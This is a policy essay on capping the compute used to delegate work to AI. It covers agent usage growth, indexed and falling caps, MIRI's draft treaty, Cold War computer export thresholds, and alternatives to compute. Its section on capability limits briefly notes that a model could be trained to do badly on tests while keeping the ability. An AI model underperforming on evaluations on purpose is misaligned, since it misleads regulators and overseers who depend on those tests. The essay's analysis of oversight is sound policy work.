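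The heaviest recorded use is inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read the company's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. Based on his April figure, use rose about 12-fold in a little over four months. Epoch AI likewise finds that this spending has recently doubled about every month.

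Willison guesses that researchers began to spend much more in late July because they gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model raised compute use by making more work worth delegating, while the price of any given level of ability was falling.

OpenAI reports that by August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. This figure measures running time, and people still did much of the steering. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

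OpenAI's staff pay nothing for each request and know the tools unusually well, so they are a poor guide to the average firm. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, compares them with outside users of Codex. Among active users with personal accounts, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but it produced 16.5% of the text that OpenAI's models wrote for this group. The average Codex user therefore generated at least 20 times as much text with it as the average user did with ChatGPT. At organisations outside OpenAI, 17.3% of users produced 63.3% of the text with Codex.

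People are also delegating longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. An automated classifier estimated the task lengths, and users may not have gotten good results from the long tasks they submitted. Still, the users who delegate most are moving towards the work that a compute cap restricts first.

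Company spending is growing too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Both figures include training. Each dollar buys more computation every year, so compute has probably grown faster than spending.

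### Cheaper work can raise total compute

When a task becomes cheaper, people usually want more of it done. Suppose the price of a task falls in step with the compute it needs, by a factor g each year, and the number of tasks people want grows by g^ε. The exponent ε, which economists call the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly buyers respond to the price. Total compute then changes each year by a factor of:

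g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

If g is 3 and ε is 0.5, people ask for 1.7 times as many tasks as before but use only 58% as much compute. If ε is 1.5, they ask for 5.2 times as many tasks and use 1.7 times as much compute. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

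The tenfold growth in tokens suggests that AI may be in the second case, but it doesn't give a clean estimate of ε because other things changed over the same period. New users arrived, companies added AI summaries to products such as web search, and models learned to do work that no model could do a year earlier.

If ε is below 1, companies eventually stop reaching the cap, as in the earlier example of constant demand. If ε is above 1, they keep reaching it, and the regulator keeps hearing complaints. These complaints aren't evidence that the cap is holding delegation steady, because the amount of work it allows still grows by a factor of g each year.

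Companies also move compute quickly when a rule restricts one use of it. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the compute its researchers used to train and test those models fell by 59%, but increased use for other kinds of model offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that limited only the most demanding AI work would probably have a similar effect, with companies using the freed chips for routine work.

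## Lowering the threshold over time

A regulator has to keep lowering the cap to hold delegation steady. If software cuts the compute needed per task threefold each year, the cap has to fall by two-thirds a year. Some laws and proposals include a power to change a compute threshold, but none sets a schedule for doing so, and as of December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had used such a power.

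### Who can change the numbers

The EU has the strongest formal power to change its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, says that the Commission "shall" amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The full Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons. The Commission would make the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it drafts. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time.

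In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had called for the threshold to be updated. The Commission had not committed to updating it, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months. In September, the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25.

Whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. It should rise if it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, because so many models now exceed it, but fall if it is meant to pick out models above a certain level of ability. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4×10^23 three years later. Article 51 gives reasons for revising the threshold but doesn't settle the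 direction. A cap on delegation would have a clearer purpose, and better software would always be a reason to lower it.

California's SB 53 gives its regulator less power. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions in the law, including the one that contains the 10^26 threshold, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

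Aguirre's proposed international agency is the only one of the three that would control a limit on running AI. Keep the Future Human proposes that the agency agree limits with its member countries, where the limits would have legal force. The agency could lower them to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if that were safe, for instance once developers could prove their systems safe. The proposal includes no review date, formula or voting rule, so it is hard to tell how fast the agency could act.

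### An indexed cap

A law could also lower the cap automatically. In the simplest version, the regulator picks an expected erosion rate, h, and divides the cap by h every January. If the true rate is g, then after n yearly cuts and a further fraction s of a year, the cap permits this multiple of the intended work:

(g ÷ h)^n × g^s

The factor g^s is the slack that builds up between cuts, even if the regulator has guessed the rate exactly. With g at 3 and yearly cuts, the cap is right on the day of each cut but permits three times the intended work just before the next one, and about 1.8 times on average over the year. Smaller quarterly cuts would reduce the peak to 1.3 times and the average to 1.15 times.

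The other factor, (g ÷ h)^n, is the error in the guess, which grows every year. A regulator that plans for a rate of 3 will have a cap that is five times too tight on the day of the fourth cut if the true rate is 2, and almost eight times too loose if it is 5.

The value of h that balances these two errors is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Even so, the cap could be too high or too low by a factor of six after four years, and by a factor of about 100 after ten. Some of the evidence also gives a wider range than 2 to 5, such as the 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the software gain on GPQA Diamond in the earlier breakdown of prices.

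Measuring progress would be safer than forecasting it. Each year, the regulator could find the least compute that any available model needs for a fixed set of tasks, then lower the cap in the same proportion. Each measurement would correct any error in the previous one, so errors would not compound. But collecting the results and writing the new limit into law take time. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and each January's cap reflects the efficiency of a year earlier, the cap is three times too loose when it takes effect and nine times too loose by the end of the year.

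The tasks would also go out of date as they leaked into training data and came to take little compute to solve. A regulator could replace the tasks every year, but would then have to multiply one year's measured change by the next, and the errors would compound again. If each measurement is off by a factor of 1.5, the typical error after four years is about 2.3-fold when the errors go in random directions, and about fivefold when they all go in the same direction. Leaked questions would probably push the errors in the same direction, because they tend to make progress look faster than it is.

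Companies would also have a reason to hide their progress. A company with an unusually efficient private method could do more work than its competitors under the same cap, and publishing the method would only bring forward the next cut to the cap. The regulator could use models that anyone can buy or download to estimate the minimum progress made, but companies might keep their most efficient systems private.

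The cuts would be expensive for chip owners. A company with 50,000 H100s, the most allowed under a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit format, would have to switch off about 33,000 of them after one year. At roughly $31,000 each, that is about a billion dollars of idle hardware. The remaining chips could do as much work as all 50,000 did a year earlier, so the company could maintain its existing output. But it would lose the growth it expected when it bought the chips, and would probably lobby against the cut.

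### Starting low

Another approach is to set the first threshold well below the level that seems dangerous, so that it can be wrong for a while without doing harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, takes this approach in a draft treaty. Aaron Scher, who made the 20-fold estimate of progress in training, is one of its lead authors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose four main limits:

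| What the draft limits | Value | Main reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Slightly below the strongest open models of August 2025, which leaves room for better algorithms |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Ban above 10^23 FLOP | Nobody can recall published models, but governments can stop large changes to them |
| Smaller training runs | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident |
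| Chips outside monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents | About $500,000 of hardware in 2025, which few individuals own |

Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold of 10^22, but would need an unusually long run to reach the ban at 10^24. The draft counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher figure, so a developer can't reduce the count by switching to lower-precision numbers.

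Sixteen chips is also close to the smallest site that inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They would still consider lowering the threshold to eight chips.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the training limits are so low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can predict how a larger training run will lower a model's loss, but they can't tell from the loss which dangerous things the model will be able to do. The predictions also assume that the algorithms and data stay the same, which they currently don't. MIRI therefore recommends keeping training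 compute below that of existing models that seem safe, even though this gives up some benefits.

MIRI also expected the treaty to take one or two years to take effect, during which the compute needed for any given ability would keep falling. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute to train as the proposed ban allows. If training compute falls threefold a year, developers could match R1 within the limit after about 15 months, or in less than six at Scher's 20-fold rate. The treaty would therefore probably start with a limit that allowed new models as good as R1. The limit could still serve its purpose, because MIRI doesn't consider R1 dangerous, but nobody can say how long it would be before developers could train a dangerous model within it.

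The same approach would work for a cap on delegation. With a tenfold margin and g at 3, a regulator could leave the cap unchanged for 2.1 years, but companies could do only a tenth of the acceptable amount of work on the first day. If the regulator also cut the cap every year, the same margin would cover the case above, in which it planned for a g of 3 and the true rate was 5, for only about 2.8 years.

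MIRI's limits would do little to restrict delegation, because the draft deliberately lets people keep using existing models at monitored sites. MIRI mentions that someone worried about job losses might want thresholds so low that nobody trains a better model than those already available. Even then, companies could delegate as much work as existing models can do.

Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can immediately change a training threshold or the 16-chip limit if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Either country could therefore end a cut after thirty days by not approving it, and might do so if its companies were losing money. With an indexed cap, a cut would stand unless both countries agreed to stop it.

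Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each. These are good precedents for one large cut but weaker ones for a cut every year, because a ship of a given size didn't become three times as powerful each year.

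The draft relies on restricting research to slow efficiency gains, because its authors don't expect revisions to the limit to keep up on their own. They argue that when the compute needed for training falls threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors have to watch shrink at the same rate. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in two and a half years.

### Thirty years of computer export controls

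Governments have tried to keep a computing threshold up to date over a long period before. During the Cold War, the United States restricted sales of powerful computers to its rivals, who could use them to design weapons and break codes. Until the mid-1980s, exporters needed approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. This rule became impossible to enforce once many companies around the world were selling personal computers by the million. In January 1985, the Commerce Department removed export controls on machines such as IBM's PC-XT.

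Supercomputers stayed under control. The United States and Japan, the main makers, at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced it with a number, 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Two years later, during a visit by President Clinton to Silicon Graphics, an employee complained that the company's workstations now exceeded the limit. The number then rose repeatedly:

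| Date | Threshold | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Replaced the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The US government had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones in countries such as China and Russia | Followed a study by Stanford University |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Applied to military and civilian buyers alike |
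| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 | Followed a request from the computer industry |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit of measurement |

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, presidents changed the export threshold seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold in total. That is about 2.4-fold a year for eight years, close to the rate at which a delegation cap might have to fall.

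The government raised the threshold mostly because ordinary computers had reached it. In a notice from around 1999, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said that common systems had surpassed the 1995 levels. The bureau expected companies to sell single chips rated above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. Four years earlier, a whole computer with that rating had counted as high-performance.

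The most useful analysis of where to put such a threshold came from the Stanford study. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that a limit makes sense only if it lies between two other numbers:

- The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machine that governments can't stop from spreading. It depends on how small the machine is, how many units companies sell and through how many dealers, and how easily a buyer can upgrade it.
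- The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding dangerous use that the lower bound doesn't already allow. A limit above it would let buyers do the very thing that the controls exist to prevent.

In mid-1995, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against cruise missiles, began at about 10,000. This left a narrow range in which to set a limit. They expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000.

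The computing power needed for a given use also gradually fell as software improved, the same trend that erodes a delegation cap. With the lower bound rising as well, only new and more demanding uses could keep requirements above it. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months, noting that the government had tended to delay reviews until industry pressure forced one. The group's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker.

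GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its claim about how hard the machines were to control, and had not examined what countries of concern could do with them. Officials couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study described as uncontrollable. Export licences for computers fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. After the rules changed, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

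The evidence for the 2002 increase was even weaker. The government justified it by saying that ten companies would soon sell a certain type of 32-processor server. When GAO contacted the ten, only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials hadn't formally studied foreign suppliers because, they said, the industry had made its case informally. The State Department defended the decision by arguing that countries could link smaller computers to get the same power, but a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked computers were not equivalent to one powerful machine.

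These revisions show that a government can change a threshold often enough to follow a fast trend. But every revision in the table relaxed the rules, and companies that would profit from looser rules supplied much of the evidence. A regulator lowering a delegation cap would depend on similar companies for data, and those companies would have an incentive to understate how efficient their systems had become.

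Western governments adopted MTOPS as their unit of computer performance in 1990 and kept it longer than they should have. By 2002, officials and companies were telling GAO that it no longer reflected how well computers performed. The Commerce Department convened experts in 2004, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added the new unit, weighted teraflops, to US rules that April. This unit gave more weight to specialised supercomputers than to clusters of ordinary processors.

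A change of unit can also hide a change in the limit. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the government had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions since 2002, and under the new rule all but one could go to countries such as China without a licence. GAO couldn't determine why officials had set the threshold at 0.75, because they hadn't recorded how they chose it. The Defense Department replied that the full list of possible military uses required by law was impractical when the technology moved so fast. A cap on delegation would have the same problem if it switched from FLOP to a unit that included memory, since regulators could use the conversion to loosen the limit unnoticed.

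### Where a falling cap meets ordinary computers

Officials could keep the export threshold workable by raising it whenever ordinary computers caught up. A delegation cap has to fall, so it moves towards ordinary computers while they move towards it. Take a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents on one cluster, and compare it with the 16 that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. About $500,000 bought those 16 in 2025. If chips keep giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, the same money will buy more every year, while the cap shrinks:

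| Erosion rate g | Years until $500,000 buys as much computing power as the cap allows | Computing power at that point, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.0 | 860 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 300 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 140 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 80 |

The meeting date depends much less on g than the cap does. Between rates of 2 and 5, the cap needed after four years varies 39-fold, but the meeting date moves only from about seven years to four. A regulator can therefore be fairly unsure of the erosion rate and still know that yearly cuts would work for less than a decade. A low starting cap delays the first cut but not the meeting date, because the cap needed in any later year stays the same.

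Enforcement would get harder well before then. With g at 3, the cap would fall below 10,000 H100s after a year and a half and below 1,000 after about three and a half years. Scher and colleagues are not confident that inspectors could find every site once the cap is below 1,000.

The test that Goodman and colleagues devised is even harder for a delegation cap to pass, because most delegated work can easily be divided among small machines. The dangerous uses they considered needed one powerful machine. For example, a weather forecast is useless if it arrives after the battle, so an army without a fast enough computer couldn't produce one in time. But a hundred small clusters can process benefit claims as well as one large one, without exchanging data. The upper bound is then the smallest machine that can run the model, which for many models is already an ordinary office server.

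The routine decisions in the earlier example needed 2×10^15 FLOP each. At 30% of their rated speed, 16 H100s could make about 415,000 of them a day. A clerk who spends five minutes on each would make 96 in an eight-hour day, so the chips would do the work of about 4,300 clerks. If the chips reached only 3% of their rated speed, as in the earlier example of a small model serving many users, they would still do the work of about 430. MIRI's draft would leave that cluster unmonitored, because its limit is meant to prevent training.

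Governments could lower a training threshold much further than a threshold for running models before it became infeasible. Barnett (2026), another MIRI researcher, writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from August, that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. Better algorithms would force governments to keep lowering a training threshold too, and Barnett thinks that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

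For this reason, Barnett recommends preventing dangerous models from being trained at all. Once one exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters that could run it. They also couldn't verify that a developer had deleted it, since the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and are easy to copy. A regulator trying to limit delegation would face both problems from the start, because the models people would use are already on sale, and many are free to download.

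Barnett also expects restrictions to become politically harder as companies, armies and households come to rely on AI, because any limit would take away something they already use. Each yearly cut in a delegation cap would therefore meet more resistance than the last, unless the reduction in the compute needed fully offset the cut. Barnett suggests slowing the spread of hardware by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres. That would make small clusters rarer, but wouldn't remove the ones that companies already own.

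For the most capable models, the lowest useful cap is roughly the few chips needed to run one copy. The 16 H100s in MIRI's limit could hold two copies of a trillion-parameter model in 4-bit format. The 15 million H100-equivalents the world had by January 2026 would make over 900,000 clusters of 16.

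## Slowing efficiency gains or measuring something other than compute

A compute cap on delegation that falls every year eventually reaches the capacity of an ordinary office server. Governments could postpone this by slowing the research that makes AI cheaper to run. They could also limit something other than compute, so that cheaper computation mattered less.

### Restricting efficiency research

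Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty is meant to slow efficiency gains. It restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on spreading a training run across many small sites. It also restricts the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. A research office would sort this work into "controlled" projects, which it would monitor, and "banned" ones, which countries could not fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

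Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut training compute 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery could make a compute limit obsolete with little warning.

Slower research could buy a regulator a lot of time. In the last section, a cap that started at 50,000 H100s shrank to what $500,000 could buy after 5.4 years. With slower software progress, the same calculation gives these dates:

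| Software progress | Annual fall in compute per task | Years if chips keep improving | Years if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3-fold | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Half as fast | 1.7-fold | 8.5 | 15 |
| A tenth as fast | 1.1-fold | 16 | 73 |

Restricting software alone has a limited effect, because chips keep getting cheaper. The draft covers chip design because a data centre with more efficient chips draws less power and is easier to hide, not because chips are getting cheaper.

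Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Progress would probably fall by less, since the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first.

A ban would have to be much broader than the one in MIRI's draft treaty to protect a cap on delegation. The draft is meant to prevent new and more capable models, so its main clause concerns the compute needed to develop them. A delegation cap also allows more delegation when someone finds a way to run an existing model with less compute. The notes to Article VIII mention inference algorithms, but the treaty encourages work on particular applications, such as an insurer training a small model to process its own claims. That insurer may cut its compute per claim several-fold.

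The number of people to monitor would grow too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Few people can improve the best models, but many programmers can shrink a model or shorten an agent's prompts.

### Checking that nobody does the research

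The draft's main tools are interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Governments could also track the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research. A country that suspected a secret project could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But each inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected country no such veto, although no member has ever requested one of its short-notice inspections.

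Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful against secret projects. An AI model could read all of a known company's code and report only suspected violations, which would keep most trade secrets from the inspectors. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run and reject any that used an unfamiliar method. A secret group might then discover a better algorithm on a few chips but be unable to use it on a large monitored cluster.

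That last check would work less well for a delegation cap. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the software data centres use to run models, but a company that found a more efficient method could use it on its own laptops and office servers.

American law has some precedents for keeping research secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the government controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the 1946 rule violates the right to free speech. A 1979 case over *The Progressive* magazine's plan to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it. AI research would be harder to contain because the relevant knowledge has already spread through private companies and public code.

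Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A broader ban increases the risk. Tracking a few thousand specialists is already intrusive, and a ban on cheaper inference would give officials a reason to inspect the code of almost any company that uses AI.

When AI systems do the research themselves, inspectors can't interview them or offer them asylum, as they could with human researchers, and anyone who has a copy of a model can make more. But Scher points out that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Regulators could scan what models write for signs of restricted research, or allow chips to run only approved models. Such a restriction on chips resembles the locks that publishers put on digital films and music, which have a poor record.

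In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously good enough at research to matter much. That judgement is probably out of date, because OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily. Their heavy use also gives a regulator a reason to restrict the delegation of AI research before other work, as the California bill on self-improving AI would. Such a limit might slow the efficiency gains that loosen the compute cap on other delegated work.

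### How much compute a new idea needs

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a compute cap might slow efficiency research without any ban. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models they were based on. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips when the paper included enough detail.

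Many of the innovations took very little computation to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on eight chips, which one H100 running at 30% of its rated speed could repeat in about a day and a half. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a model to check whether the answers got worse. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's training across machines, took almost no computation but used hardware with a combined speed equal to about 50 H100s.

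Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model (around 10^21 FLOP). Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The example delegation cap of 50,000 H100s is about 6,000 times larger than eight H100s, so it would hardly affect such research. Inference research may need even less compute, since it can often start from a model that is already trained. For example, the distillation experiment by Thinking Machines Lab would take about a week on one eight-chip server.

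The study probably understates the compute that researchers used, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models. It also omits closed models and everything after pre-training. But researchers with fewer chips would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner, and they might turn to ideas that save compute. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that existing laws give developers one more reason to use less compute. A cap on inference would be a stronger incentive, because a company at its limit could use every operation it saved to do more work.

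However, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A delegation cap of 10^20 FLOP/s that fell threefold a year would drop below the speed of the hardware used for a typical innovation after about three years. It might then start to slow research, but only if it covered research clusters as well as commercial ones. Some of the growth may also reflect researchers' greater access to compute rather than greater need.

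### The dispute over compute as a measure

The case for measuring something other than compute began with training thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the thresholds that governments have adopted shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will gain at a given scale. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker led a research lab, suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting FLOP, and other ways to identify the models that need scrutiny.

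Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk. Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its abilities, and abilities predict its risk, but each prediction is imperfect. They therefore want to use a threshold only as a first filter. Developers above it would have to report to the regulator and test their models, and the results would determine any further restrictions. Heim and Koessler think Hooker overlooks this use and misdescribes the laws that already include thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, takes much the same position and recommends reviewing the threshold regularly.

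*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well. If a threshold for registering models is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. The same is true of a reporting threshold for inference, but the argument doesn't support a cap, because a cap set too low stops useful work and no later test corrects the mistake.

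Other arguments for training thresholds apply poorly to inference thresholds. Heim and Koessler say that developers can't easily evade a training threshold, because with a given method, less compute produces a weaker model. But a company can switch a routine job to a smaller model in an afternoon and get equally useful results. Training thresholds also spare small firms because large training runs are expensive, while an inference threshold low enough to affect routine decisions would apply to many of them.

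Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing is stronger for inference, because the compute needed for a given task keeps falling. Her argument that models' abilities are unpredictable matters less for limiting delegation, because the regulator can examine a finished model.

Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a threshold including inference would be harder to administer, because it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. For someone trying to limit delegation, that dependence on use is an advantage.

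But inference compute would select the wrong organisations even as a first filter. An insurer that decides a million claims a day at 2×10^15 FLOP each needs about 77 H100s running at 30% of their rated speed. If the compute needed per claim falls threefold each year, the insurer needs nine after two years. A reporting threshold of 1,000 H100s would never apply to this insurer, but it would apply to a software company whose agents each day complete 26 of the 80-hour projects from the earlier example.

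### Alternatives to compute

The main alternatives differ in what a regulator has to observe and how cheaper inference affects them:

| What the rule limits | What the regulator observes | Does cheaper inference loosen it? | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips or operations | Yes, as compute per task falls | Low in large data centres, high in offices and homes |
| Capability | A model's test results | Partly, because longer reasoning raises scores | Moderate: testers need the model but not its users' data |
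| Revenue of the AI supplier | Company accounts | Yes, as prices fall | Low |
| Size of the organisation using AI | Accounts, staff or customers | No, but a small organisation can delegate more | Low |
| Particular decisions | Records of who decided and how | No, but human review becomes relatively more expensive | High: inspectors need case files |

A regulator could limit capability instead of compute by banning the use of models that score above some level on a set of tasks. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt can change the result, and that a developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability. Pistillo and colleagues add that it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

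A capability limit would not restrict how often people use a permitted model, so cheaper inference would still allow more delegation every year. The limit would also loosen somewhat, because a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems. Testers would need to set a compute budget for their tests, and users might later be able to afford ten times that amount.

One compromise is effective compute, which adjusts the count of operations for better algorithms, as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set a limit of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, which would cover ever smaller training runs as methods improved. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use this unit yet, because researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate it and the figures could reveal a company's private methods. A version for inference would require separate estimates for each kind of task.

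**Size and revenue.** Company accounts are easy to check, and the California and New York laws already use a revenue test of $500 million. But as prices fall, the same revenue covers more tasks. At 10 cents a task, $500 million in revenue covers five billion tasks a year. If the price falls 13-fold, it covers 65 billion. A revenue limit would therefore loosen faster than a FLOP cap, and it would not cover people who run open-weight models themselves.

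Cheaper hardware can also take companies out of a law's scope. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, a training run that costs $140 million one year would cost $94 million the next, and the law would not cover an identical model trained at the lower price.

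Regulators could also base thresholds on user numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign that a model has a large impact on the market. Delegation begins only when people use a model, so Heim and Koessler's objection that regulators can't count users before release doesn't matter here. A more serious problem is that user numbers don't reflect how much each person uses a model, which can range from asking one question a week to running agents all day.

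A rule could instead depend on the size of the organisation delegating work to AI, such as a bank or a government department. Cheaper inference would not change which organisations it covered. But the rule would need a second measure of how much they delegated, and a small firm could automate all its decisions without being covered.

A law can also set rules for particular uses of AI, as Heim and Koessler recommend for hiring, education and public services. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already limits some delegation by giving people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for consent, some contracts and cases that national law allows. The AI Act requires human oversight of systems for high-risk uses, but an amendment postponed the main duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according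 to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

Such rules don't loosen when software improves, and they apply wherever the model runs because the duty falls on whoever makes the decision. An insurer that moved its claims model from a data centre to office laptops would avoid a compute meter but would still need a person to decide the claims.

Cheaper AI gives companies more reason to make human review superficial. A regulator could check for this by using payroll and case records to calculate the average time spent on each decision. Suppose 50 reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year. If they approve 500,000 decisions, they have 9.6 minutes for each. If they approve 20 million, they have about 14 seconds, and the model is in effect deciding. A minimum average review time would limit delegation without depending on the efficiency of chips or algorithms,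 although reviewers could still spend the required time approving whatever the model proposed.

Inspectors would have to read many organisations' files, which contain medical, financial and family details. Auditing a random sample of cases or limiting the rule to a short list of serious decisions would reduce the intrusion.

A short list of decisions would also leave most work uncovered. A law can name a single recorded event, such as the refusal of a benefit claim, but it could not list in advance the thousands of small choices in a software project. Rules about particular decisions therefore work best for short, routine judgements, which a compute cap barely affects.
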